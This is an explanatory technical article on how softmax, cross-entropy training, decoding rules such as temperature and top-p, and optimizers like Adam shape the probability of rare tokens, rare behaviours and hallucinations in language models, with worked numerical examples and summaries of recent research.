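# How training losses shape the probability of rare outputs in language models

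## How a language model assigns a probability to every token

A language model is a computer program that takes text and returns a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. To produce text, a computer runs the model, chooses one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chat assistants answer questions this way. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), explains that agents that operate other software also work this way, because their possible actions are additional tokens to generate.

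A language model gives every token some probability at every step, so no text is impossible. A garbled word, a stranger's telephone number and instructions for a crime are unlikely to varying degrees. How unlikely they are depends largely on the training loss, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the targets set by the training data. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss.

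### From hidden vector to probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin use the example text "So long and thanks for". A neural network, now usually a transformer, turns each token of this text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of computation. The list it produces at the last position, called the hidden vector, holds whatever the network has computed about what should come next. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the hidden vector has 16,384 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, according to *Transformers*, a chapter from an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's book.

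The output layer converts the hidden vector into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The layer is a matrix with one column per token, each as long as the hidden vector. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the hidden vector by the matching number in that token's column and adds up the results. Many models also use this matrix, transposed, to turn incoming tokens into vectors, so each token has one set of numbers for both purposes.

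Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin shrink the vocabulary to four tokens to show the arithmetic. Suppose the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to 7.49. Dividing gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

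Three properties of this function matter for unlikely tokens. First, an exponential is never zero, however negative the logit, so even absurd continuations get some probability. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) traces the unreliable tail of a model's distribution, the many tokens that each have very low probability in a given context, to this property. Second, the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. The gap between "all" and "that" is 1.7, which makes "all" $e^{1.7}$, or about 5.5, times as likely. For a token to be a million times less likely than another, its logit must be about 13.8 lower, and for its probability to be exactly zero, the gap would have to be infinite. Third, the probabilities share one denominator. If training raises the logit of "all" and leaves the other three logits unchanged, the probabilities of the other three tokens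 still fall.

### The loss, and the stages of training

Cross-entropy is the loss that turns a large body of text into a model. In general it compares two probability distributions, but in language modelling one of them is trivial: the training text contains one actual next token, which gets probability 1, and everything else gets 0. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{the token that came next}).$$

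If the text continues with "all", the loss in the four-token example is −log 0.44, about 0.81. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.5. If the model had given "that" a probability of one in a million, the loss would have been 13.8. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) points out that the loss approaches infinity as the probability of the observed token approaches zero. The formula includes only the observed token's probability, so the other tokens affect the loss only through the softmax denominator. The gradient of the loss, which determines how training moves each logit, reaches the other tokens' logits through that denominator.

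During this training, the model always receives the true preceding text, even where its own prediction was wrong. This is called teacher forcing. During generation, the model instead continues from its own earlier output, including any odd tokens.

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a current model into four stages:

- Pretraining applies cross-entropy to enormous quantities of text, mostly from the web.
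- Instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, applies the same loss to a smaller collection of instructions with suitable responses, and counts only the tokens of the response.
- Preference training uses pairs of responses to one prompt, and makes the response that a person or another model chose more probable and the rejected one less so.
- Reward training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, has the model generate its own responses and favours those that turn out to be correct.

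### The probability of a whole text

A model only ever produces next-token distributions, but these fix the probability of any longer text. One multiplies the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

For a complete text, the product of token probabilities also includes the probability of a special token that marks the end, which the model predicts like any other token. *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023) includes this token in its definition. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" then has probability 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the cross-entropy losses of the tokens add up to minus the log of the probability of the whole text.

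These products of token probabilities shrink quickly as an answer gets longer, so even an ordinary answer can have a very low probability. A 100-token answer has a probability of about one in 38,000 if every token has a probability of 0.9, and about 8 in 10³¹ if every token has a probability of 0.5.

### Three meanings of "rare"

This is partly why the word "rare" is confusing when people apply it to language models. It can describe a token, a particular sequence or a kind of behaviour, and a low probability for one implies little about the others.

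A rare token is one that seldom occurs in the training text, counted across all contexts. The surname "Woolf" is an example, assuming it is a single token, yet a good model should assign it a probability close to 1 after the words "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is Virginia". A common token can likewise be in the tail of the distribution for a particular context. "Of" is among the most common words in English, but Jurafsky and Martin use it as their example of an unlikely continuation of "so long and thanks for".

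An improbable sequence is one exact string of tokens with a low probability. As the arithmetic above shows, nearly every text of reasonable length is improbable, including the one the model produces. A low probability alone is therefore almost no evidence that an output is strange.

Rare behaviour means a whole class of outputs that a model seldom produces, for example answers that help with a crime. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) supplies the quantity to go with it, the elicitation probability: the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt shows a specified behaviour. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that count as instances,

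$$p_B(x) = \sum_{y \in B} p(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $B$ the set of answers with the behaviour. Each term may be vanishingly small and the sum still considerable, because there are so many ways to phrase the same thing.

A preference pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset shows that an unwanted answer can consist entirely of common words. A user is going out to a movie and asks the model to impersonate them in a chat with their daughter, who is home alone. The chosen answer declines, and the rejected one reads, "Sure, what's her name? I think it'll be fun to chat with her!" Making every rare token in the vocabulary less likely would not make this answer less likely. Making this exact answer less likely would not be enough either, because a model can agree to the request in countless other words. The probability of the behaviour is the total probability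 of all the answers that agree.

### How decoding rules change the distribution

The model supplies a distribution, and a separate decoding rule is used to choose a token from it. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. It gives the same text every time, and Jurafsky and Martin describe the results as generic and often repetitive. Plain random sampling draws each token with the probability the model gave it. Most other common rules modify the distribution before sampling from it.

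Temperature is a constant, τ, that divides every logit before the softmax. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which a τ below 1 widens and a τ above 1 narrows. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. This shrinks the smallest probabilities by the largest factor, but never to 0. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the probability of the token "that" from the earlier example rounds to 0 at τ = 0.1, but its actual value is about 4 in 100 million.

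Truncation sampling picks a set of allowed tokens, sets the probability of all others to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. Top-k allows the k most likely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, which allows the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The table applies these rules to the four-token example.

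| Decoding rule | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens everywhere, while the number top-p keeps depends on the context. Hewitt and colleagues give two examples from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. After the word "The", top-p allows more than ten thousand tokens. After "My name", the model gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with p = 0.95 excludes every other token, including "was", which would also fit. Other rules use a cut-off on the probability itself. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) defines ε-sampling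 as keeping tokens above a fixed probability, and min-p as keeping those with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. Li and colleagues add that models that have been through the later training stages often have sharply peaked distributions, so only a few tokens remain after truncation at each step.

The frequency of a rare behaviour therefore depends on both the model and the decoding rule. In the impersonation example, suppose the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.96 as the first token of the answer and "Sure" a probability of 0.03. With these probabilities unchanged, plain sampling starts about 3 answers in 100 with "Sure", and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 starts about 1 in 1,000 that way. Top-p sampling never starts an answer with "Sure" at p = 0.95, but does so about 3 times in 100 at p = 0.98.

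### How small risks add up

Under plain sampling, bad tokens that each have a negligible probability can together make it likely that a long answer contains at least one. Part of this probability builds up within a single step, because there are so many bad tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* describes the tail of the distribution as tens of thousands of candidate tokens that are over-represented in the aggregate. Suppose that, with a vocabulary the size of Llama's, 100,000 tokens would be nonsense in some context and each has a probability of one in a hundred million. The chance of sampling one of them at that step is then 0.1%.

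The rest takes place over the length of the answer. If bad tokens hold a share ε of the probability at every step, an answer of T tokens avoids them all with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, and so contains at least one with probability

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^T.$$

With ε = 0.1% and T = 500, this risk is about 39%. It is under 10% for a 100-token answer and over 99% for a 5,000-token one. Keeping the risk to 1% over 500 tokens would require a per-step share of about 0.002%, fifty times smaller. The calculation is a simplification, because the share in real text varies from step to step, and one odd token may be harmless or may spoil everything after it. Truncation addresses the problem at each step. Finlayson and Koller (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that cutting tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has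 a nonzero true probability.

In the impersonation example, nearly all of the risk lies in the first token, because once an answer has begun with "Sure", the friendly words that follow are likely. A longer answer is therefore not much more dangerous than a short one, but the risk grows with the number of times people ask. A behaviour with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 independent answers to the same prompt. Elicitation probabilities also differ greatly between prompts, and according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few prompts where they are highest.

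## What cross-entropy does to tokens that are rarely the right answer

The risk in a long answer depends on how much probability training leaves on bad tokens at each step. In pretraining, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss largely determines that probability.

### The gradient on each logit

Call the token that actually came next the target, *y*. Putting the softmax into the loss gives

$$\text{loss} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

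The first term changes only with the target's logit. The second changes with every logit, and its derivative with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the softmax probability $p(i)$. So

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p(i) - 1 & \text{if } i = y \\ p(i) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A gradient descent step on the logits, with step size η, raises the target's logit by η(1 − p(y)) and lowers every other logit by η times that token's own probability. Because the probabilities sum to 1, these changes sum to zero over the vocabulary. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, analyse three losses that also penalize bad examples. Two of them, unlikelihood training and ExMATE, have the same gradient as cross-entropy when the weight of the penalty is set to zero.

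In the four-token example, suppose the text continues with "all". The gradients are −0.56 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". One step with η = 1 changes the probabilities from 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 to about 0.64, 0.20, 0.11 and 0.06. The largest relative drop is about 41%, for "the", the strongest competitor, and the smallest is about 24%, for "that", which was already unlikely.

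Cross-entropy does not depend on how bad a wrong token is. If a near-synonym of the right token and a nonsense token have the same probability, the loss pushes both down equally. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes cross-entropy in reinforcement learning terms, as giving every wrong token a reward of 0.

A context can have several correct continuations. If token *i* follows it in a share q(i) of cases, the average gradient on that token's logit is p(i) − q(i). This is zero for every token only when the model's probabilities equal the data's, and the loss is lowest there because the average loss is a convex function of the logits. For example, if a token follows the context once in a million cases and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, then over a million cases its logit falls 999,999 times by a millionth of η and rises once by almost η, and these changes cancel.

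### Why the push fades

If a token never follows a context, its logit only ever goes down, but each push is proportional to the probability the token still has. The simplest way to see the effect is to hold the softmax denominator, or normalizer, fixed. A small fall in the logit then lowers the probability by the same proportion, so each step removes about ηp². Treating the steps as continuous gives $dp/dt = -\eta p^2$, with the solution

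$$p(t) = \frac{p_0}{1 + \eta p_0 t},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability and *t* the number of steps. The probability halves after $1/(\eta p_0)$ steps. At η = 1, a token that starts at 0.001 halves after 1,000 steps, and one that starts at 0.000001 halves only after a million. Bringing the first token down to one in a million takes about a million steps, and bringing it down to one in a billion takes about a billion. It never gets to zero.

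In real training the denominator also grows as the logits of the correct tokens rise, which lowers every wrong token's probability further. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) solves this fuller version for a single context in which *k* tokens are equally likely and the rest of a vocabulary of size *d* never occurs. Late in training, the KL divergence between the model and the true distribution is about $k(d-k)/(td)$, which nearly equals the total probability left on tokens that never occur. When *d* is much larger than *k*, this total is about *k/t*, so the model leaves more probability on bad continuations in contexts that have many good ones. After a million steps at η = 1, the total is about one in a million if only one token is correct, and one in 10,000 if a hundred are.

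### What the calculation leaves out

These derivations treat the logits in each context as numbers that training can change freely. In a real model, all contexts share the columns of the output layer. Each step changes a token's column by its logit gradient times the current hidden vector. This also moves the token's logit in other contexts, most strongly where the hidden vectors are most alike. If a token is wrong after one phrase and right after a similar one, training pushes its logit in opposite directions.

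Sharing between contexts matters even more because, as Zucchet and colleagues note, any given context longer than a few tokens appears at most a handful of times in natural text. A model can't train on one such context for a million steps, so most of what it learns about that context's unlikely next tokens must come from training on other contexts.

The sharing also limits how a step can change the logits. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) reports that when the hidden vector has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, a step moves the logits in a different direction from the one the logit gradient indicates. Adaptive optimizers, which rescale the step for each weight, further alter how the logits move.

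Even in a model with shared weights, learning is slow when the target distribution is peaked. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer softmax model to copy the outputs of a fixed model of the same shape. With sharply peaked targets, the loss fell in proportion to $t^{-1/3}$ over $t$ training steps, so halving it takes eight times as many steps. In saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, the loss also fell with an exponent close to 1/3, once they subtracted a fitted constant for the loss that more training cannot remove. This is evidence about the average loss, not about any particular tail token, and their theory leaves out the noise in real gradients.

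Zucchet and colleagues studied the tail directly by training a small transformer on artificial text in which each word depended only on the two before it, so they knew every true probability. The model consistently put some probability on words that never follow a given pair, and it fitted the true distribution worse for pairs with many possible continuations than for equally frequent pairs with few. They found a similar but messier pattern in two sizes of OLMo 2, another open model, when they treated the larger model's probabilities as the true ones. One reason they give for the messiness is that natural contexts resemble each other, so a model can predict a rare one well from what it learned elsewhere.

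Rounding adds a smaller complication. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that once a token's probability p exceeds about 0.9999999, single-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − p to zero. The gradient for that token then vanishes while the gradients for all the others remain, so they no longer add up to zero. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments, this affected 30–40% of tokens, often formatting or programming syntax.

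### Two mistakes with different costs

As a wrong token's probability shrinks, cross-entropy pushes it down less, because a small amount of wasted probability adds little to the loss. Suppose a model gives one millionth of its probability to tokens that never occur. The other tokens share the remaining 0.999999, which adds about 0.000001 nats to the loss on each prediction (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If a token does occur and the model gave it a probability of one in a million, the loss on that prediction is 13.8 nats.

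The second loss, however, occurs only when the token appears. If the token's true frequency is one in a million, a probability of one in a million is correct and the 13.8 nats are unavoidable. If the model gives it one in a trillion instead, the loss at each occurrence is 27.6 nats. Averaged over all predictions, this mistake adds about 0.000013 nats, which is also tiny. Wasting a small amount of probability adds about as many nats as the amount wasted, while the loss from giving a real token too little probability has no upper limit.

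In general, the average loss in a context splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i q(i) \log p(i) = \underbrace{-\sum_i q(i) \log q(i)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} + \underbrace{\sum_i q(i) \log \frac{q(i)}{p(i)}}_{\text{forward KL divergence}}$$

Cross-entropy is the entropy of the data plus the forward KL divergence from the data to the model. Training cannot change the data's entropy, so minimizing cross-entropy means minimizing the forward KL divergence, which weights each token's term by the token's frequency in the data. A token that never occurs has a weight of zero, so its probability affects the loss only by leaving less for other tokens. Reverse KL, which matters in reward-based training, uses the model's probabilities as weights and therefore heavily penalizes a model for giving probability to such tokens.

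If a model gives bad tokens a total probability of 0.1% at every step, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of containing at least one, as calculated earlier. Yet this adds only 0.001 nats per token to the loss. Liu and colleagues take 1.69 nats, from an earlier study of how loss depends on model size and data, as an upper bound on the average entropy of the next token in text. An increase of 0.001 nats is hard to notice in a loss of that size, so a low average loss is poor evidence that bad tokens have negligible probability.

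### Why zero would often be wrong

A loss that drove the probability of every unseen continuation to zero would cause other problems, because much of what people write is new. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, expect that unseen sentences would keep some probability even in samples many orders of magnitude larger than all the text now available for training. They compare a sentence about a pond full of Diet Coke in a Montreal park with a string of half-formed words. Probably neither has ever occurred in a sample of English. A model that only counted past occurrences would give both a probability of zero, yet the first is far more likely to appear in new text.

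Statisticians call the total probability of all items absent from a sample the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate of it, from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the number of items that appear exactly once divided by the sample size. If 200 items in a sample of 1,000 observations appear once, the chance that the next observation is new is about 20%. The reasoning is that if we removed one observation at random, it would be new to the remaining 999 only if its item had appeared once, which is true of 200 in 1,000.

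The estimate gives the total probability of all unseen items but does not identify them. A language model has to spread that total over particular sentences, and where it has learned no pattern that separates true sentences from false ones, it will give some of the probability to false ones.

### The argument that calibrated models state falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a formal version of this for hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, about arbitrary facts such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the training text contains no errors and that each document states at most one such fact. They call a model calibrated if, on average, the statements it generates with a given probability occur in natural text with that same probability. This condition applies to whole facts, however they are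 worded, rather than individual tokens. Kalai and Vempala point out that older models that predict each word from the previous two are calibrated on tokens but mostly produce gibberish.

The argument has three steps. The share of facts that appear only once in training estimates how often natural text states a fact the model has not seen. A calibrated model must give unseen statements roughly that much probability. Among those statements, false ones vastly outnumber true ones and the training data cannot tell them apart, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. In the simplest version, with a probability of at least 99%,

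$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts seen exactly once and *n* is the number of training documents.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) extends the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know", and explains why cross-entropy leads to calibration. Suppose we multiply the probability of every answer above some threshold probability by a factor *s*, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. At *s* = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to *s* equals the total probability the model gives these answers minus their share in the data. This is the earlier p − q gradient for a group of answers instead of one token. If the slope is not zero, a small change in *s* would reduce the loss,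 so a model flexible enough to make that change has not finished training.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts several corrections, which matter for smaller datasets. With 364 wrong dates for each person, perfect calibration and a million training examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8%. With a billion examples, it is about 19%. The paper also proves that a calibrated model need not have an error rate much above 20%.

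Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 lists of movie facts, such as actor, title and director, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. That is well below the share itself, but miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts it. The coefficients varied a lot between models and datasets, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect more than any particular number.

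The theorem assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, as Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation*. How widely the theorem applies depends mainly on this assumption, which is reasonable for a stranger's birthday but not for a new sum, because a model that has learned arithmetic can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that there is no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts that follow rules, or about facts that recur in the training text, as the titles of published articles usually do. When models invent article titles, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity.

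A second objection is that nobody has to use a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues agree, and describe a system that answers what it can from a database and a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. They claim that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. They also reproduce OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

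Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Under the same assumption about unseen statements, Das and Srivastava prove that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data very probably gives some to false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. The effect of miscalibration depends on where it moves probability. Miao and Kearns repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which made models overconfident about facts they had seen, and hallucination fell by up to 40%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses the same bigram set-up to study differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example. The resulting miscalibration made hallucination more frequent.

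### Losses with a floor and losses with exact zeros

Label smoothing treats the tail differently. It keeps the softmax but takes a share α of the target probability from the observed token and spreads it equally over the whole vocabulary. With *V* tokens, the gradient on a wrong token's logit becomes p(i) − α/V, so training pushes the token's probability down only while it is above α/V, and pushes it up when it is below.

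With α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the floor is about 0.0000008 per token, but the floors add up to 10% of the total probability. If a model fitted these targets perfectly, plain sampling would pick a token at random from the whole vocabulary about one step in ten. Greedy decoding would be unaffected, because adding the same amount to every token's probability does not change which token is most likely. Google's original transformer, a translation model from 2017, used α = 0.1 and did not generate text by plain sampling.

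Sparsemax replaces the softmax with a function that can return exact zeros. It subtracts a threshold from every logit, sets negative results to zero, and chooses the threshold so that the rest add up to 1. For the logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, the threshold is 0.55, which leaves 0.65 for "all" and 0.35 for "the". Entmax is a family of functions that starts with softmax and includes sparsemax. Its common 1.5 version does a similar subtraction and then squares the values that are left.

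| Function | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Entmax (1.5) | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

Cross-entropy is infinite when the observed token has a probability of zero, so these functions need their own losses, which stay finite. The gradient on each logit is again the model's probability minus the target. Training therefore stops lowering a token's logit once its probability reaches exactly zero, and raises it again only when the token is the right answer, where the gradient is −1. If the model wrongly assigns zero to a legitimate token, however, that token can't be sampled in that context. A single such error on new text also makes the average cross-entropy infinite, so developers can no longer use it to compare models.

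Softmax with plain cross-entropy remains the usual choice for pretraining. Kalai and colleagues call cross-entropy the standard pretraining objective, and the 2026 analyses by Zucchet and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both treat softmax with cross-entropy as the normal set-up for large language models. Developers of the largest closed models publish too little about their training to rule out exceptions. When current systems give a token a probability of exactly zero, they usually do so during generation, through truncation sampling.

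## How the optimizer shifts the probability of rare tokens

The calculations so far assume plain gradient descent. Most developers of language models instead use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Some now use a newer optimizer called Muon, but Kar (2026) notes in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* that they usually apply it to the hidden layers and still train the output layer with AdamW. AdamW is a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Adam's division matters most for rare tokens, because their gradients vary most in size.

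### Many small pushes down, one large push up

Each training step averages the gradients over a batch of tokens. Suppose a token makes up one in a million tokens of the training text, each batch has 1,000 tokens, and the model ignores context and always gives this token its correct probability of one in a million. The token appears in about one batch in 1,000. In every batch without it, the gradient on its logit is 0.000001, which pushes the logit slightly down. In a batch that contains it once, the gradient is 0.000001 − 0.001 = −0.000999, which pushes the logit up 999 times as hard.

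Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on one batch at a time, adds up these pushes. If the token appears exactly once every 1,000 batches, the pushes cancel, as in the earlier one-in-a-million example.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The setting $\beta_2$ controls how many steps the second average covers, roughly $1/(1-\beta_2)$. The common values 0.95 and 0.999 give 20 and 1,000 steps. The effect is easiest to see in RMSProp, an older optimizer that works like Adam but uses the current gradient instead of the first average.

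When the rare token appears, its large gradient immediately raises the average of squared gradients, so RMSProp divides the upward push by a large number. The average then decays until the token appears again, so the divisor shrinks and the downward pushes grow. By Kar's formulas, with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ the upward push in this example raises the logit by about 25η and the 999 downward pushes lower it by about 33η, so the logit falls even though the probability was correct.

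### How fast a model learns rare tokens

The same division also helps a model learn rare tokens. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each covered about a tenth of the text. Adam reduced the loss in every group, while SGD barely changed it in the least frequent ones. There are so many different rare tokens that together they make up a large part of the text, so slow progress on them also slows the drop in average loss.

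A simplified model in the paper explains why a higher learning rate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each token has a separate error, and its gradient is proportional to how often the token occurs. The most common token limits the learning rate, because its weights become unstable if the steps are too large. If it is 10,000 times as frequent as some rare token, then even the highest safe learning rate removes only a ten-thousandth of the rare token's error per step. Sign descent uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same fixed amount, so it does not have this limit. In the paper's experiments, it performed much like Adam. For another simple case, Kunstner and colleagues prove that under gradient descent, the loss on a token with frequency π falls in proportion to $1/(\pi t)$ over time *t*, while under sign descent it falls exponentially, at a rate that does not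 depend on π.

They also checked whether something other than token frequency could explain the gap:

- They added about 10,000 rare classes of five images each to a set of handwritten digits, so that rare classes made up half the data. An image model trained with gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam made progress on both halves.
- Two other image architectures, a ResNet and a vision transformer, showed a similar gap on an imbalanced version of the ImageNet photo collection, and little or none on balanced data.
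- The gap appeared in a linear model with random inputs, so it does not require a deep network.
- It also appeared when each step used all the data, so it does not come from rare tokens missing from most batches.
- Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD's results.

Together, these controls are good evidence that imbalance alone can slow gradient descent on rare classes. Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that imbalance is the only reason Adam does better, and they describe imbalanced data that gradient descent fits quickly.

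*Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) qualifies this explanation by attributing much of the gap between Adam and SGD to SGD's low learning rate. In their models, SGD diverged at rates much above 0.5, while dividing by recent gradient sizes gave Adam effective rates 100 to 10,000 times higher. They then capped the size of each layer's update and, separately, the gradient for each token in the output layer. With both caps, SGD trained stably at rates of 100 to 300. In a model with a billion parameters, its validation loss fell from 3.95 to 2.60, against 2.51 for Adam, which cut the gap from 57% to 3.5%. Token frequency still matters in this explanation, because early in training the squared gradient for a token in the output layer grows roughly in proportion to the token's frequency, so common tokens need the cap. Glentis and colleagues report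 the average loss, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from rare tokens.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, found cases where imbalance does not predict the gap. On human DNA, split into five symbols with nearly equal frequencies, SGD's final loss was still about 11% higher than Adam's. On the imbalanced ImageNet data that Kunstner and colleagues had used, a more modern architecture and a cap on gradient size removed about 93% of the gap. SGD also tended to do better with small batches and Adam with large ones. In language models, though, Adam does seem to help most in the output layer. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small GPT with Adam on the output layer and SGD everywhere else, 69% of the gap disappeared.

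So the gap can occur without imbalance, and imbalance isn't always enough to cause it. These experiments measured overall loss, and they don't contradict the more specific finding that ordinary SGD is slow to learn rare tokens in a language model.

### Where a rare token's probability settles

Kar examines what probability a rare token would end up with if training continued indefinitely. The analysis uses a unigram model, which has one adjustable logit per token and gives the same probabilities in every context. The correct probability of a token is then its frequency in the training text, *q*.

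Suppose the token appears once every *N* batches, and let

$$\kappa = N(1-\beta_2) \approx \frac{1-\beta_2}{qB},$$

where *B* is the number of tokens in a batch. κ compares the gap between appearances with the time over which the average of squared gradients decays. A fraction *s* of the way through the gap, that average has fallen by a factor of about $e^{\kappa s}$. The divisor is its square root, so a downward push at that point is $e^{\kappa s/2}$ times as large as the first one. Averaged over the whole gap, the downward pushes are $2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)/\kappa$ times as large as they would be with a constant divisor. For the upward push to balance them, the token's probability must be too low by the same factor:

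$$\frac{p}{q} = \frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}.$$

This ratio is 0.77 at κ = 1, 0.22 at κ = 5 and 0.034 at κ = 10. The token in the earlier example has κ = 1, so RMSProp would hold its probability at about 77% of the correct value. The learning rate does not appear in the formula because it scales the upward and downward pushes equally. A lower learning rate only makes the probability take longer to settle.

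The formula translates into token frequencies as follows.

| Tokens per batch | $\beta_2$ | κ = 1 (settles at 77%) | κ = 5 (22%) | κ = 10 (3.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 410,000 | 1 in 820,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.999 | 1 in 4.1 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 41 million |
| 1 million | 0.95 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200 million |
| 1 million | 0.999 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 10 billion |

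Kar proves that under sign descent, the logit of any token that appears in fewer than half of the batches keeps falling on average, however unlikely the token already is. The token's probability therefore never settles at a fixed value.

Adam can also lower the probability of a token that never occurs much faster than gradient descent can. With a learning rate of 1 and a fixed softmax denominator, gradient descent takes about 9 million steps to reduce such a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10 million. Adam divides a steady gradient by its own size, so it lowers the logit by roughly the learning rate η per step, regardless of the token's probability. With η = 0.003 and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the same tenfold drop takes fewer than 1,000 steps. The updates shrink only when the gradient becomes smaller than ε, a tiny constant that Adam adds to the divisor.

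### Tests of the prediction

Kar first simulated a single token. When the token appeared at regular intervals, RMSProp's result matched the theory closely, and adding Adam's momentum made little difference. When it appeared at random, the formula was still roughly right for κ below 1, but for κ of 2 or more the bias was much larger than the formula predicted. Random gaps are sometimes much longer than average, and a gap twice as long produces more than twice the downward push.

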